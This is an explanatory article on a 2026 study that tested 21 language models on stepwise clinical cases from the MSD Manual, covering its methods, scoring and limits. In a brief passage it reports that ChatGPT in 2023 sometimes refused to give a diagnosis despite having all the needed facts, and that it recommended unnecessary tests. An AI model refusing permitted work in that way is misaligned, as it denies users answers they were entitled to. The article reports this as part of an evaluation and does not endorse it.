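# How the 2026 Mass General Brigham study tested language models on stepwise clinical cases

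## What the study asked, and the 2023 ChatGPT study it grew from

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them on 29 written patient cases, revealing each case's facts in a fixed order and asking questions at every step. *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal, published their paper, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, on 13 April 2026. All the models did worst when they had to say which conditions could explain a patient's first symptoms, and none gave a fully correct answer to more than one in five of these questions. They did best at the end of a case, when they had the test results and had to name the condition.

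The study came from the MESH (Medically Engineered Solutions in Healthcare) Incubator at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston. The incubator dates from 2016 and is an in-house center for innovation and entrepreneurship, according to Mass General Brigham's *Breakthrough Innovation Wins 2025 MESH Disruptive Innovation Prize*. It helps clinicians, engineers and students develop projects and start companies. Its executive director, the physician Marc Succi, is the study's corresponding author. The lead author, Arya Rao, is an MD-PhD student at Harvard Medical School.

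The group wanted to know whether off-the-shelf models, without added medical databases or tools, perform reliably from the first symptoms to treatment. Vendors were by then marketing such models for use with patients and citing high benchmark scores. Succi's group had run a similar test on ChatGPT in 2023. In Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, he said that talk of AI replacing doctors had grown since then, and added, "Three years later, I wanted to see what changed."

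### From a list of possibilities to a diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could still explain a patient's findings at a given point. According to Cleveland Clinic's patient page *Differential Diagnosis*, the doctor asks about symptoms, reviews the medical history and examines the patient before drawing up the list, then orders tests. The final diagnosis is the condition the doctor settles on after seeing the results.

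A cold, acid reflux and an allergy can all cause a cough. In *Medical Testing Decisions*, Mandell describes how a doctor's questions begin to separate them. A runny nose and a sore throat suggest a viral infection, heartburn suggests stomach acid, and a pet in the home suggests an allergy. Often the conversation and the examination are enough to identify the cause. Otherwise, they still shorten the list, which limits the number of tests.

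A short list of possible diagnoses matters because tests make mistakes. Mandell gives the example of a test with a 10% false positive rate, used for a condition that a patient has at most a 5% chance of having. If 5 of 100 such patients have the condition, the test flags those 5 correctly and about 10 others wrongly, so a positive result is about twice as likely to be wrong as right. If the chance of the condition were 50%, the same test would flag 50 patients correctly and about 5 wrongly, so a positive result would usually be right. Doctors therefore try to test for a condition only when they have some reason to suspect it.

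According to the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), clinicians typically consider several possible diagnoses at once, then revise and narrow the list as information arrives. When only one or two remain, they verify the leading diagnosis by checking whether it accounts for the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether a single condition explains everything. They can treat before they are certain, once they have reduced the uncertainty enough to choose well, and the patient's response to treatment may lead them to reconsider other diagnoses.

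*Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol for a trial in emergency departments, summarizes earlier research that found misdiagnosis was most common when physicians had not considered the correct condition. Physicians who lacked the right hypothesis tended to explain away the evidence that did not fit. Succi argues that the early list of possible conditions matters because it determines which laboratory tests a physician orders, and the tests determine how much information comes in and how quickly the physician reaches a final diagnosis.

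### Why the authors released each case in steps

Many of the most-cited evaluations of language models in medicine have used questions from licensing exams, above all the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). A typical question describes a patient in one block of text, with history and examination findings already gathered, and asks for the single best answer. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are tempting because they are easy to obtain, standardized and simple to score, but they object that the format leaves out most of what makes clinical reasoning hard. A doctor has to combine facts that arrive over time, act while several explanations are still open, and make a series of decisions that each depend on the earlier ones. A model could do well on the exam without being able to do any of this, so the researchers tested for these abilities by releasing each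 case in steps. In *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's press release for the study, Rao said of the models that with this method "we move past treating them like test-takers."

Some exam items also ask two or three consecutive questions about one patient, which candidates must take in order, as USMLE's *Step 2 CK Test Question Formats* explains. Each question refers back to the same opening description and has one best answer. The MESH group's cases also come with lists of options, but several options may be correct, and new facts arrive between questions. Susana Manso García, a general practitioner who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), judged the approach closer to real practice than traditional multiple-choice tests, though she pointed out that written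 cases cannot capture the interaction between doctor and patient.

A second reason to move away from exam questions, even realistic ones, is that models now score close to 100% on many of them, as the Stanford researcher Ethan Goh noted in comments quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A test that nearly every model passes is little help in judging which model is better or whether a new one has improved.

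OpenAI created HealthBench to address the same problem. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, with criteria for judging a model's responses. The MESH paper also criticizes this benchmark, saying that it and similar ones use language models to generate both the test cases and the marking rules, which raises doubts about whether the cases are realistic and whether the scores measure what they should.

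The authors' worry applies to HealthBench's grading and to some of its conversations, but not to its marking criteria. Some of the conversations were synthetically generated, and others came from people deliberately trying to provoke bad answers. To grade the responses, a language model reads each one and decides whether it meets each criterion. But physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria, as Fierce Healthcare reported and the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) confirms. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. In the authors' own study, clinical experts wrote the cases and medical students marked the answers, with no language model in either role.

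### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The group had first tried the stepwise method three years earlier, on a single model. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could work through a whole clinical encounter, recommending tests, reaching a diagnosis and choosing treatment. Three of the nine authors (Rao, Succi and Adam Landman) also worked on the 2026 study.

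The 2023 study used the version of ChatGPT that was online on 9 January 2023. It ran on GPT-3.5, handled only text and could not search the internet. The researchers tested it on all 36 case studies then available on the website of the MSD Manual, a medical reference, after removing the questions that required looking at an image. A user pasted each case into ChatGPT one portion at a time, with the questions in their original order. Each case had its own session, so the model could draw on earlier parts of the same case but not on other cases. Because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, three users ran every case separately with identical prompts.

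The remaining questions fell into five types. Differential diagnosis questions asked which of several conditions were still possible given the available facts. Three other types asked which diagnostic tests were appropriate, what the final diagnosis was, and how to manage the patient. Miscellaneous questions asked for medical knowledge related to the case but not necessarily about the patient.

ChatGPT earned a point for each decision that matched the MSD Manual's answer, so a question that listed several tests and asked whether each was appropriate was worth several points. The score for a question was the points earned divided by the points possible, averaged over the three runs. Two scorers independently entered ChatGPT's responses into the MSD Manual's web pages, and they never disagreed.

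ChatGPT's overall accuracy was 71.7%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 69.3% to 74.1%. It did worst on differential diagnosis, at 60.3% (54.2% to 66.6%), and best on final diagnosis, at 76.9% (67.8% to 86.1%). Its accuracy on management was 68%, according to Mass General Brigham's press release, *ChatGPT Shows ‘Impressive’ Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*. Accuracy on individual cases ranged from 55.9%, for a 31-year-old woman with recurrent headaches caused by a pheochromocytoma (a rare adrenal tumor), to 83.8%, for a 28-year-old man with testicular cancer. The researchers saw in this a possible link between how common a condition is and how well ChatGPT handles it, although two cases at the extremes are weak evidence for one.

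The authors ran a linear regression to separate the effect of question type from other influences. The regression estimates how much each factor changes the score when the others stay fixed. The authors chose miscellaneous questions as the baseline because these test general knowledge more than reasoning about a patient.

| Question type | Difference from miscellaneous questions, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | P value |
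|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | −15.80 (−22.90 to −8.70) | <.001 |
| Management | −7.44 (−13.93 to −0.9) | .02 |
| Diagnostic testing | −6.62 (−13.42 to 0.18) | .06 |
| Final diagnosis | −0.89 as printed (−6.42 to 8.21) | .81 |

The minus sign on the last coefficient looks like a misprint, since the interval beside it centers on +0.89. Either way, ChatGPT was about as accurate in naming a final diagnosis as in answering general medical knowledge questions. The patient's age, the patient's gender and the urgency of the case, which the authors rated on a five-level emergency triage scale, made no significant difference. All these factors together explained only 8.3% of the variation in scores. The authors suggested that randomness in the model's answers might account for some of the rest. Differences in difficulty between questions probably contributed too.

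Rao and colleagues put most weight on the 16.6-point gap between differential and final diagnosis. ChatGPT answered differential questions with only the history, symptoms and physical examination, and final-diagnosis questions after it also had the test results. They concluded that the model becomes more accurate as it receives more clinical information. That is plausible, and the gap was statistically significant overall and within most of the individual cases. But differential questions required a judgment on each of several conditions, while final-diagnosis questions required a single diagnosis, so the design cannot separate the effect of missing information from the effect of the question's form.

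ChatGPT sometimes recommended unnecessary tests or treatments, and on several questions it refused to give a diagnosis although it had all the facts it needed. When a question called for a drug and a dose, ChatGPT was more likely to get the dose wrong than the drug.

ChatGPT may also have seen the cases before, since 34 of the 36 were online by September 2021, when its training data ended. The authors considered this immaterial because they were testing the tool as people would use it, and because the MSD Manual's answers represent the standard of care that a model ought to reproduce. That position is reasonable for judging whether ChatGPT is useful, but it is weaker support for a claim about reasoning, because a model can reproduce an answer from its training data without working it out.

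In the press release, Succi estimated that ChatGPT performed at about the level of a new medical graduate, but acknowledged that no real benchmark existed. The group had not given the cases to any doctors for comparison. He also said that physicians add the most value in differential diagnosis, the stage the 2026 study returned to.

### What changed by 2026

The second study kept the stepwise order, the three runs per case and the MSD Manual as its source, but changed much of the rest.

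| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 36 | 29 |
| Models | ChatGPT, version of 9 January 2023 | 21 models from five developers |
| Image questions | Removed | Included for models that accept images |
| Scorers per answer | Two | One |
| Credit | A point for each correct decision | Full credit only for a fully correct answer |
| Summary measure | Average accuracy | Average accuracy, failure rate and a composite, the PrIME-LLM score |

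The differential diagnosis figures in the two press releases count different things, so they don't show that the models became worse. ChatGPT's 60% accuracy in 2023 is the share of individual decisions it got right, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. The 2026 failure rates, which were above 80% for every model, are the share of questions not answered fully correctly. If a question lists ten conditions and a model judges nine of them correctly, the answer scores 90% under the 2023 method but counts as a failure in the 2026 rate. *Clinical performance of AI models*, a commentary from the physician Peter Attia, puts the 2026 models' accuracy on differential diagnosis at around 75%, based on the same answers that produced the failure rates above 80%.

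The rise from 60% to about 75% does not measure how far the models have improved, because the cases, the marking and the use of image questions had all changed, and nobody ran the 2023 version of ChatGPT under the new conditions. The regression results are also hard to compare because the two studies used different baselines. The 2026 analysis compares each question type with diagnostic testing, as HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports, whereas the 2023 analysis used miscellaneous questions. Measured against diagnostic testing, the 2023 deficit on differential diagnosis shrinks from 15.8 points to 9.2. In both studies, final diagnosis ranked first and differential diagnosis last, which is easier to compare because rankings do not depend on the baseline.

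## The 29 cases and the order in which they release information

Rao and colleagues took 29 case studies from the January 2025 update of the MSD Manual, which is called the Merck Manual in the United States and Canada. Independent clinical experts had written the cases for teaching, and peer reviewers had checked them before publication. The models received the questions in the Manual's wording. Because the questions and answers existed before the study, the team could not have written them to favor a result. It also had to accept the Manual's choice of diseases, its phrasing and its judgment of which conditions counted as correct.

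The 2023 study used all 36 cases then online. In the main text of the 2026 paper, the Mass General Brigham researchers neither list their 29 cases nor explain why they used fewer. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) still counted 36 when they tested three models on the Manual's cases in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*. The Manual's editors may have withdrawn some cases in the 2025 update, or the Mass General Brigham researchers may have left some out. A selection by the researchers could have made the set easier or harder.

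The 2026 paper reports 16,254 responses from 21 models over three runs. That works out to 258 questions per model in each run, or about nine per case.

### A case from first page to last

Each case is a series of web pages that a reader opens in order. Merck Manuals' *Right Testicular Mass in a 28-yo Man*, number 018 in the Manual, illustrates the format. It has 13 pages: four with facts about the patient, eight with questions, and one with a closing explanation. Of the 36 cases in the 2023 study, ChatGPT scored highest on this one, but it is uncertain whether it is among the 29 in the 2026 study.

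The first page is the history of the present illness. A man has come to an outpatient clinic because of a lump in his right testis. About a month ago, he noticed a hard area in the shower that felt "like a marble," and he waited to see whether it would change. It has not grown and does not hurt. He had a normal ultrasound four years ago, after a bicycle race caused brief discomfort, and no doctor mentioned a lump at his annual examinations, so the lump is probably new. At this point, it could be in the testis or beside it, and either solid or filled with fluid.

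The review of systems comes next, a routine set of questions about symptoms in each part of the body. The man has no fever, pain when urinating or discharge, which makes an infection less likely. He also has no cough, back pain or weight loss, any of which might suggest a cancer that had spread.

The third page covers his medical history. He reports no urinary or sexually transmitted infections and knows of no relatives with urinary or genital cancer. Much of the page, including a shoulder operation, a desk job and an exercise routine, has no obvious bearing on the lump, so whoever is working through the case has to decide what to ignore.

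On the fourth page, the physical examination, the doctor feels a firm, painless mass in the middle of the right testis. The epididymis, the coiled tube behind the testis, feels normal on both sides, and the doctor finds no enlarged lymph nodes in the groin. The page also describes a thin man who looks fatigued and older than his age, which fits badly with his saying he feels well and with his body mass index of 24.4, near the top of the normal range.

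The differential diagnosis question comes only on the fifth page: "At this time, the differential diagnosis should include which of the following?" The question allows more than one answer. The page also comments on varicocele, a swelling of the veins in the scrotum. According to Merck Manuals, a varicocele feels like a "bag of worms" and is separate from the testis, so the examination has already given a reason to leave it off the list.

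At this stage there are no test results and nobody knows whether the lump is solid, but the leading diagnosis is fairly clear. In the closing explanation, Merck Manuals puts testicular cancer at the top of the differential for any adult with a firm mass confined to the testis, especially between the ages of 14 and 35. It is harder to judge which less likely conditions also belong on the list.

The sixth page has a question about the most appropriate next step, which again may have several answers. Whatever the reader chooses, the seventh page opens with "Appropriate testing is done" and shows a scrotal ultrasound for the reader to interpret. The eighth page has the final diagnosis question, about "the most likely cause of a solid testicular mass." Anyone who misread the ultrasound, or could not view it, learns from this question that the lump is solid.

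By the ninth page, testicular cancer is a confirmed diagnosis, and the question is about treatment. The case doesn't explain how the doctors confirmed it, which in practice takes several steps. *Testicular Cancer*, the Merck Manuals' general page on the disease, describes blood tests for tumor markers, which can help but are not definitive, and then an operation to remove the testis through the groin. A pathologist then examines the tissue.

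Three extra questions come before the closing explanation. The first is about the most common solid cancer in men aged 14 to 35, and the answer is testicular cancer, the diagnosis confirmed on the previous page. It tests general knowledge, which the 2023 study classed as miscellaneous, but a model could guess the answer from what it had just read.

### How the steps vary between cases

Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man* begins with the same four kinds of information but has a longer sequence of tests. For two months, the man has felt pressure in the middle of his chest when he exerts himself, most recently when he shoveled snow. It goes away within 10 to 15 minutes if he rests. He has high blood pressure and acid reflux, he has smoked for 25 years, and his father had a heart attack at 43.

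| | Testicular mass | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of information before the differential question | 4 | 4 |
| Steps between the differential and the final diagnosis | Next steps; interpretation of an ultrasound | Immediate steps; first test result; interpretation; further testing; second test results |
| Extra questions | 3 | 4 |
| Total pages | 13 | 17 |
| Final diagnosis | Testicular cancer | Angina pectoris (chest pain from a temporary shortage of blood to the heart muscle) |

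In the chest pain case, test results arrive in two batches, and the second batch comes after a question about which tests are relevant. The testicular case has one test result. A model therefore gets more chances to revise its assessment in some cases than in others.

Not every case contains every step either. Chai and Zomorrodi left out questions that required looking at an image and then counted how many of the 36 cases contained each of the others:

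| Step | Cases that include it, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 36 |
| Final diagnosis | 33 |
| Treatment | 32 |
| Relevant diagnostic testing | 21 |
| Essential immediate steps | 12 |

Rao and colleagues say that their five question types match the structure of the Manual and that every stage is a required part of the workflow. Chai and Zomorrodi counted 15 of the 36 cases as having no question on relevant testing. If the 29 cases came from the same 36, at least eight of them had no such question, unless Rao and colleagues counted other questions as diagnostic testing, which they may well have done. For example, the next-step question in the testicular case is worded as a management question, but the next step is an ultrasound, so it could count as either testing or management. A differential diagnosis question is easier to recognize because it has its own page in every case.

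The wording of that question varies, however. In the testicular case, it is about the conditions that the differential "should include." In the chest pain case, Merck Manuals asks which diagnoses "cannot be excluded at this time." Taken literally, the second wording calls for a longer list, because a doctor might leave an unlikely condition off a working list without being able to exclude it, particularly before any tests. The case's author had to decide which conditions belonged on the list, and a model that decided slightly differently would lose all credit for the question, since only a fully correct answer counted. Some of the failures on differential diagnosis may therefore reflect disagreement about what belongs on the list, but the failure rate alone cannot show how many.

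### How much the models knew at the differential stage

Mass General Brigham's press release said that the researchers began with basics such as age, gender and symptoms, then added examination findings and laboratory results. That is a fair outline of the order, but readers could easily think the differential question came right after the symptoms. The release is probably why some coverage gives the impression that the models had little more than a list of complaints to work from. *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says the chatbots' lists of possible diagnoses were based on "initial patient symptoms." In his interview with Healthcare Innovation, Succi illustrated the differential stage with a patient who arrives in the emergency department short of breath, when the doctor may know the patient's demographics and has only "minimal, uncertain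 information."

In both examples, the question follows a detailed account of the illness, a review of symptoms throughout the body, the patient's medical, family and social history, and a complete physical examination. Rao and colleagues reported the same for the whole set in 2023. The models did not have test results at that point.

This makes the low scores more troubling, because the models failed at a point where a doctor would have finished talking to and examining the patient, which Mandell notes is often enough to identify the cause. But it also makes the scores weaker evidence for Succi's explanation that the models do badly because early information is scarce. In the testicular case, the information already pointed strongly to one disease. The study also doesn't show how the models would respond to a person who types two or three symptoms into a chatbot, since the cases contain no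 question that early.

### A fixed schedule of facts

The format also means that a model never chooses which questions to ask the patient, which parts of the body to examine or which tests to order. Someone has already asked the useful questions and written up the answers in medical language. Other evaluations try to measure how well a model gathers information by having it ask the questions.

The schedule also keeps a model's mistakes from limiting the information it receives later. A model that left cancer out of its differential and chose no imaging would still receive the ultrasound two pages later. Mass General Brigham acknowledged in the press release that the models received the next information even if they had failed at the differential step. In a clinic, a doctor who did not suspect cancer might never order the ultrasound, and it might be months before anyone learned that the lump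 was solid. The scores for final diagnosis therefore show how often a model reaches the right diagnosis when someone else has chosen the tests well, not how often it would do so if it had to direct the investigation itself.

The fixed schedule makes the models easier to compare because they all get the same facts, so differences in their scores cannot come from one model having ordered a better test. An early mistake also has less effect on later scores, which makes it easier to see which steps cause errors. It could still have some effect, because the models' earlier answers stayed in the conversation.

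Chai and Zomorrodi removed more of this influence by giving their models, with each new question, the correct answers to all the earlier ones. The models therefore had the correct differential when they chose tests, and also had the correct tests and their results when they named the final diagnosis. Chai and Zomorrodi ran three models (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) at two randomness settings. At each model's better setting, accuracy on final diagnosis was between 96.8% and 98.4%. Chai and Zomorrodi attribute this to the complete information, which leaves little uncertainty.

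Models in Chai and Zomorrodi's study did worst on diagnostic testing, scoring 39.4% to 50.8%, compared with 61.9% to 71.6% on differential diagnosis. In both MESH studies, they did worst on differential diagnosis. The figures cannot be compared directly with those of Rao and colleagues, because Chai and Zomorrodi tested different models, sorted the questions differently and scored more leniently, giving credit for the share of correct options that a model selected. Both teams found final diagnosis the easiest step, but they disagreed about the hardest, even though their cases came from the same source. Which step is hardest therefore seems to depend partly on how researchers present and mark the cases.

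### How representative the cases are

In 2023, Rao and colleagues described the Manual's cases as canonical and common in health care, and cautioned that results might differ for patients with unusual presentations. In the chest pain case, for example, the patient's description on the first page almost exactly matches Merck Manuals' closing definition of angina as discomfort that is typically brought on by exertion or stress and relieved by rest. Some of the diseases are uncommon, such as pheochromocytoma, on which ChatGPT scored lowest in 2023, but a rare disease can still appear in its textbook form.

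Real patients often forget when a symptom began, have several illnesses at once, or show only some of the expected signs. Chai and Zomorrodi point out that the Manual's cases lack much of the ambiguity and noise of real practice, where health records may be incomplete or contradict one another. The testicular case has almost no such ambiguity or noise, apart from the occasional line about the man's tired appearance. High scores on such cases therefore probably overstate how well a model would do with ordinary patients.

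Textbook cases may also widen the gap between scores for differential and final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues argue that language models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. For example, a model that considers only testicular cancer fails the differential question if the answer key includes any other condition, but it is right when it later gives testicular cancer as the final diagnosis. With an atypical patient, the same habit could lead to the wrong final diagnosis, which would bring the two scores closer together.

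The small number of cases limits the precision of the results. With one differential question per case, the figures for that stage rest on about 29 questions. A model that fails 24 of them has a failure rate of 83%. If the cases were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on the whole pool would run from about 65% to 92%. Every rate in that range is high, so the small sample does not undermine the main finding, but the exact percentage is uncertain. Running each case three times shows how much a model's answers vary between attempts, but it does not reduce this uncertainty because it adds no new patients.

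Comparisons between groups of patients are less reliable. Rao and colleagues found the highest failure rates in cases about young and middle-aged adults, and lower rates in cases about children, except in differential diagnosis. Dividing 29 cases by age leaves few in each group, so one or two difficult diseases can account for such a pattern.

Some cases were also consistently hard for models from all five developers. The paper interprets this as a sign of broad limits in reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge of particular fields. But a badly worded question or a debatable answer key would also make a case hard for every model. Having a panel of doctors answer the same questions could have helped distinguish these problems from limits in the models' reasoning.

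### Whether the models had seen the cases before

The 21 models may have been trained on the cases, as ChatGPT may have been in 2023. If a model reproduces published answers from its training data, its score overstates how well it would perform on cases it was not trained on.

Merck Manuals offers its reference works, including the case studies, free to professionals and the public. Rao and colleagues had found that 34 of the 36 earlier cases were online by September 2021, so if the 29 cases of 2026 came from the same set, at least 27 of them had been online since then. All 21 models came out in 2024 or later, so their developers had plenty of time to collect the pages. The answers could also have entered the training data through the 2023 paper, which names testicular cancer as the answer to the case of the 28-year-old man and lists the title and final diagnosis of every case in an appendix.

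The Manual's general page on testicular cancer gives the same sequence of ultrasound, tumor markers and surgery that the closing explanation of case 018 recommends. A model that learned the sequence from that page could apply it to other patients, whereas one that memorized the case may go wrong if the patient's details change. The published questions can't distinguish between them because both models would give the same answers.

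Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out earlier exposure to the cases. Developers seldom disclose their training data in enough detail for outsiders to check. The researchers turned off web search where they could, which stops a model from looking up a case during the test but doesn't affect what it learned in training. One could test for memorization by altering a decisive finding in a case to see whether the model's answer changes, or by writing new cases in the same format and comparing the scores. Rao and colleagues report neither check in the main text.

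Exposure to the answers would probably raise scores, so it probably doesn't explain the low scores on differential diagnosis. If the models had seen some of the answers and still failed more than 80% of these questions, they would probably do worse on new cases of the same kind. The high scores on final diagnosis are less reliable, because the models could have remembered some of the answers.

Exposure to the cases during training may also have helped models more with the final diagnosis than with the differential. The closing explanations of both example cases name the diagnosis, the main tests and the treatment, but neither lists the conditions that belonged in the differential. A model trained on those explanations would have seen the answer to the final diagnosis question but had much less help with the earlier one. This could explain part of the gap between the two stages, even if the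 weakness in differential diagnosis is real.

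## How each case was put to the models

Rao and colleagues ran the 29 cases on 21 general-purpose models from five developers. They classed 11 as reasoning models, meaning their developers had explicitly optimized them to work through several steps before giving a final answer.

| Developer | Classed as reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro, GPT-o3-Mini, GPT-5 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
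| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Grok 3 |

The analyses ran from January to December 2025, and all five developers have since released stronger models. In Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, another clinical-case test, the top five of 20 models were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no clear difference between first place and the other four. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the fewest violations in one part of *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, among other models, on long conversations.

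As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the MESH test on any of these newer models. An October review, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), still relies on the results for the original 21 models, which were released in 2024 and 2025. How far the weakness in differential diagnosis has shrunk since then is unknown.

### What each request contained

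A model accessed through an application programming interface (API) does not carry information from one request to the next, so a program must resend the conversation so far with each new prompt. Rao and colleagues did this for 18 of the 21 models. Each request began with a system message (a standing instruction) that defined the clinical task, followed by all the earlier prompts and answers for that case, and then the new prompt.

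The first three requests for the testicular mass case would have looked roughly like this, where S is the system message, P a prompt and A an answer from the model:

| Request | Full contents | What is new | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, P1 | P1: the history, review of systems, medical history and examination, with the differential diagnosis question | A1: the conditions it would include |
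| 2 | S, P1, A1, P2 | P2: the question about the next step | A2: the steps it would take |
| 3 | S, P1, A1, P2, A2, P3 | P3: the ultrasound, with the question about what it shows | A3: its interpretation |

By the ninth question of a case, the request would contain nine prompts and eight answers, but no grades or correct answers. Only new facts or the wording of a later question could reveal an earlier mistake. Chai and Zomorrodi, by contrast, supplied the correct answers as they went along.

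The schematic shows the four pages of patient information in a single prompt with the first question. This is an assumption, because Rao and colleagues describe in the main text what a request contained but not where they divided the cases. If they sent the pages one at a time, the model would have replied several times before it reached the differential diagnosis question.

The researchers tested GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro and GPT-o3-Mini through a web page instead of the API. They entered the parts of each case in order in one continuous session and relied on the website to track the conversation. The result should be similar, but the researchers could not control exactly what the website passed to the model, and they mention the system message only for the API. They list the mix of access methods as a limitation. All three web models are in the reasoning group, so the access method could account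 for a small part of any difference between the reasoning models and the others.

### How earlier answers can affect later ones

If a model leaves cancer out of its differential for the testicular mass, that incomplete list is still in its context when it interprets the ultrasound. The list may cause another error, or the new facts may help the model recover. Recent research has found evidence of both.

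In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving school math problems, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also in the MESH study, kept between 58% and 66% of their single-message performance when the pieces were spread over several turns.

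According to Laban and colleagues, the models give a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own wrong attempts. The two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the rest. Their answers were about a third longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

Newer models have the same problem. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Accuracy averaged 91.7% when the whole task was in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several turns. The loss varied greatly by task. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43%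 on database queries.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier answers make its later ones worse by removing the earlier answers. On math problems revealed piece by piece, accuracy partly recovered when the researchers replaced those answers with a placeholder. In real conversations, an AI judge found errors or habits carried over from earlier answers in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2. The researchers retested 96 of these by replacing the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and having GPT-5.2 respond again. The judge no longer found the problem in any of them. Some of the problems would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, since the researchers retested only responses that the judge had already flagged. Still, a drop from 96 to zero is hard to explain by chance or by the length of the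 conversation alone.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *TurnFlow* (2026) reports that many tasks that models repeatedly failed over several turns became solvable once all the facts were in one prompt, and attributes the failures to earlier commitments that override current requirements. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user wants. Their explanation fits the MESH cases less well, because the Manual's questions state the task explicitly.

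The losses in these studies are probably larger than any in the MESH study. In Laban's tasks, a model may lack a necessary fact until the last turn, so an early answer must be partly a guess. The MESH cases consist of separate questions, each with an answer that the case's author considered justified by the facts given so far. Laban and colleagues found that models score higher on tests made of separable questions than on their own tests.

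### Evidence from medical cases

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, came closer to the MESH design. They divided 1,035 written medical cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models in two ways. In one version, the model saw the diagnostic question and the answer options at the start, with instructions to wait until it had enough information, and could change its answer later. In the other, the question came only after the last piece. These are the accuracies of three of the models on 600 cases in the style of the US licensing exam:

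| Model | All facts in one prompt | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

All three models often answered too soon. The two OpenAI models corrected nearly all of their early mistakes as they received more facts, and finished within two points of their single-prompt accuracy. Med42-v2-70B, an older open model adapted for medicine, finished 18 points below its single-prompt accuracy. It did better when the question came last, so committing to an early answer seems to have held it back.

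Most of the MESH models are probably more like the OpenAI models here than like Med42. If so, a poor differential would have had little effect on their final diagnoses, because the models would usually have corrected themselves once they saw the later test results. This would also fit the high final diagnosis scores in the MESH study.

Other kinds of medical conversation cause larger losses in accuracy, but they contain difficulties that the MESH cases do not, such as attempts to talk the model out of a correct answer. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) let a model choose the correct answer and then suggested wrong alternatives one by one. On difficult cases from JAMA journals, GPT-4o's final accuracy was 16.8 points lower than when it saw all the options in one prompt, while the newer GPT-5.2's was only 2.3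 points lower.

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the follow-ups, though the follow-ups may have been harder. The MESH cases gave models the facts in a fixed order, but in *MedRoundsQA* (2026) models had to ask for them, and their accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower than when they received a complete record.

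### Why long conversations do not explain the weak differentials

In both example cases from the Manual, the differential diagnosis is the first question. If the patient information came in the same prompt, the model had no earlier answers to mislead it. The questions on testing, final diagnosis and treatment came later, when the conversation contained more of the model's own text. If long conversations lowered the scores, they would have lowered the later ones most and narrowed the gap between differential and final diagnosis. The models did worst on the differential diagnosis, so something else must explain those scores, perhaps the missing test results, the form of the question or the strict marking.

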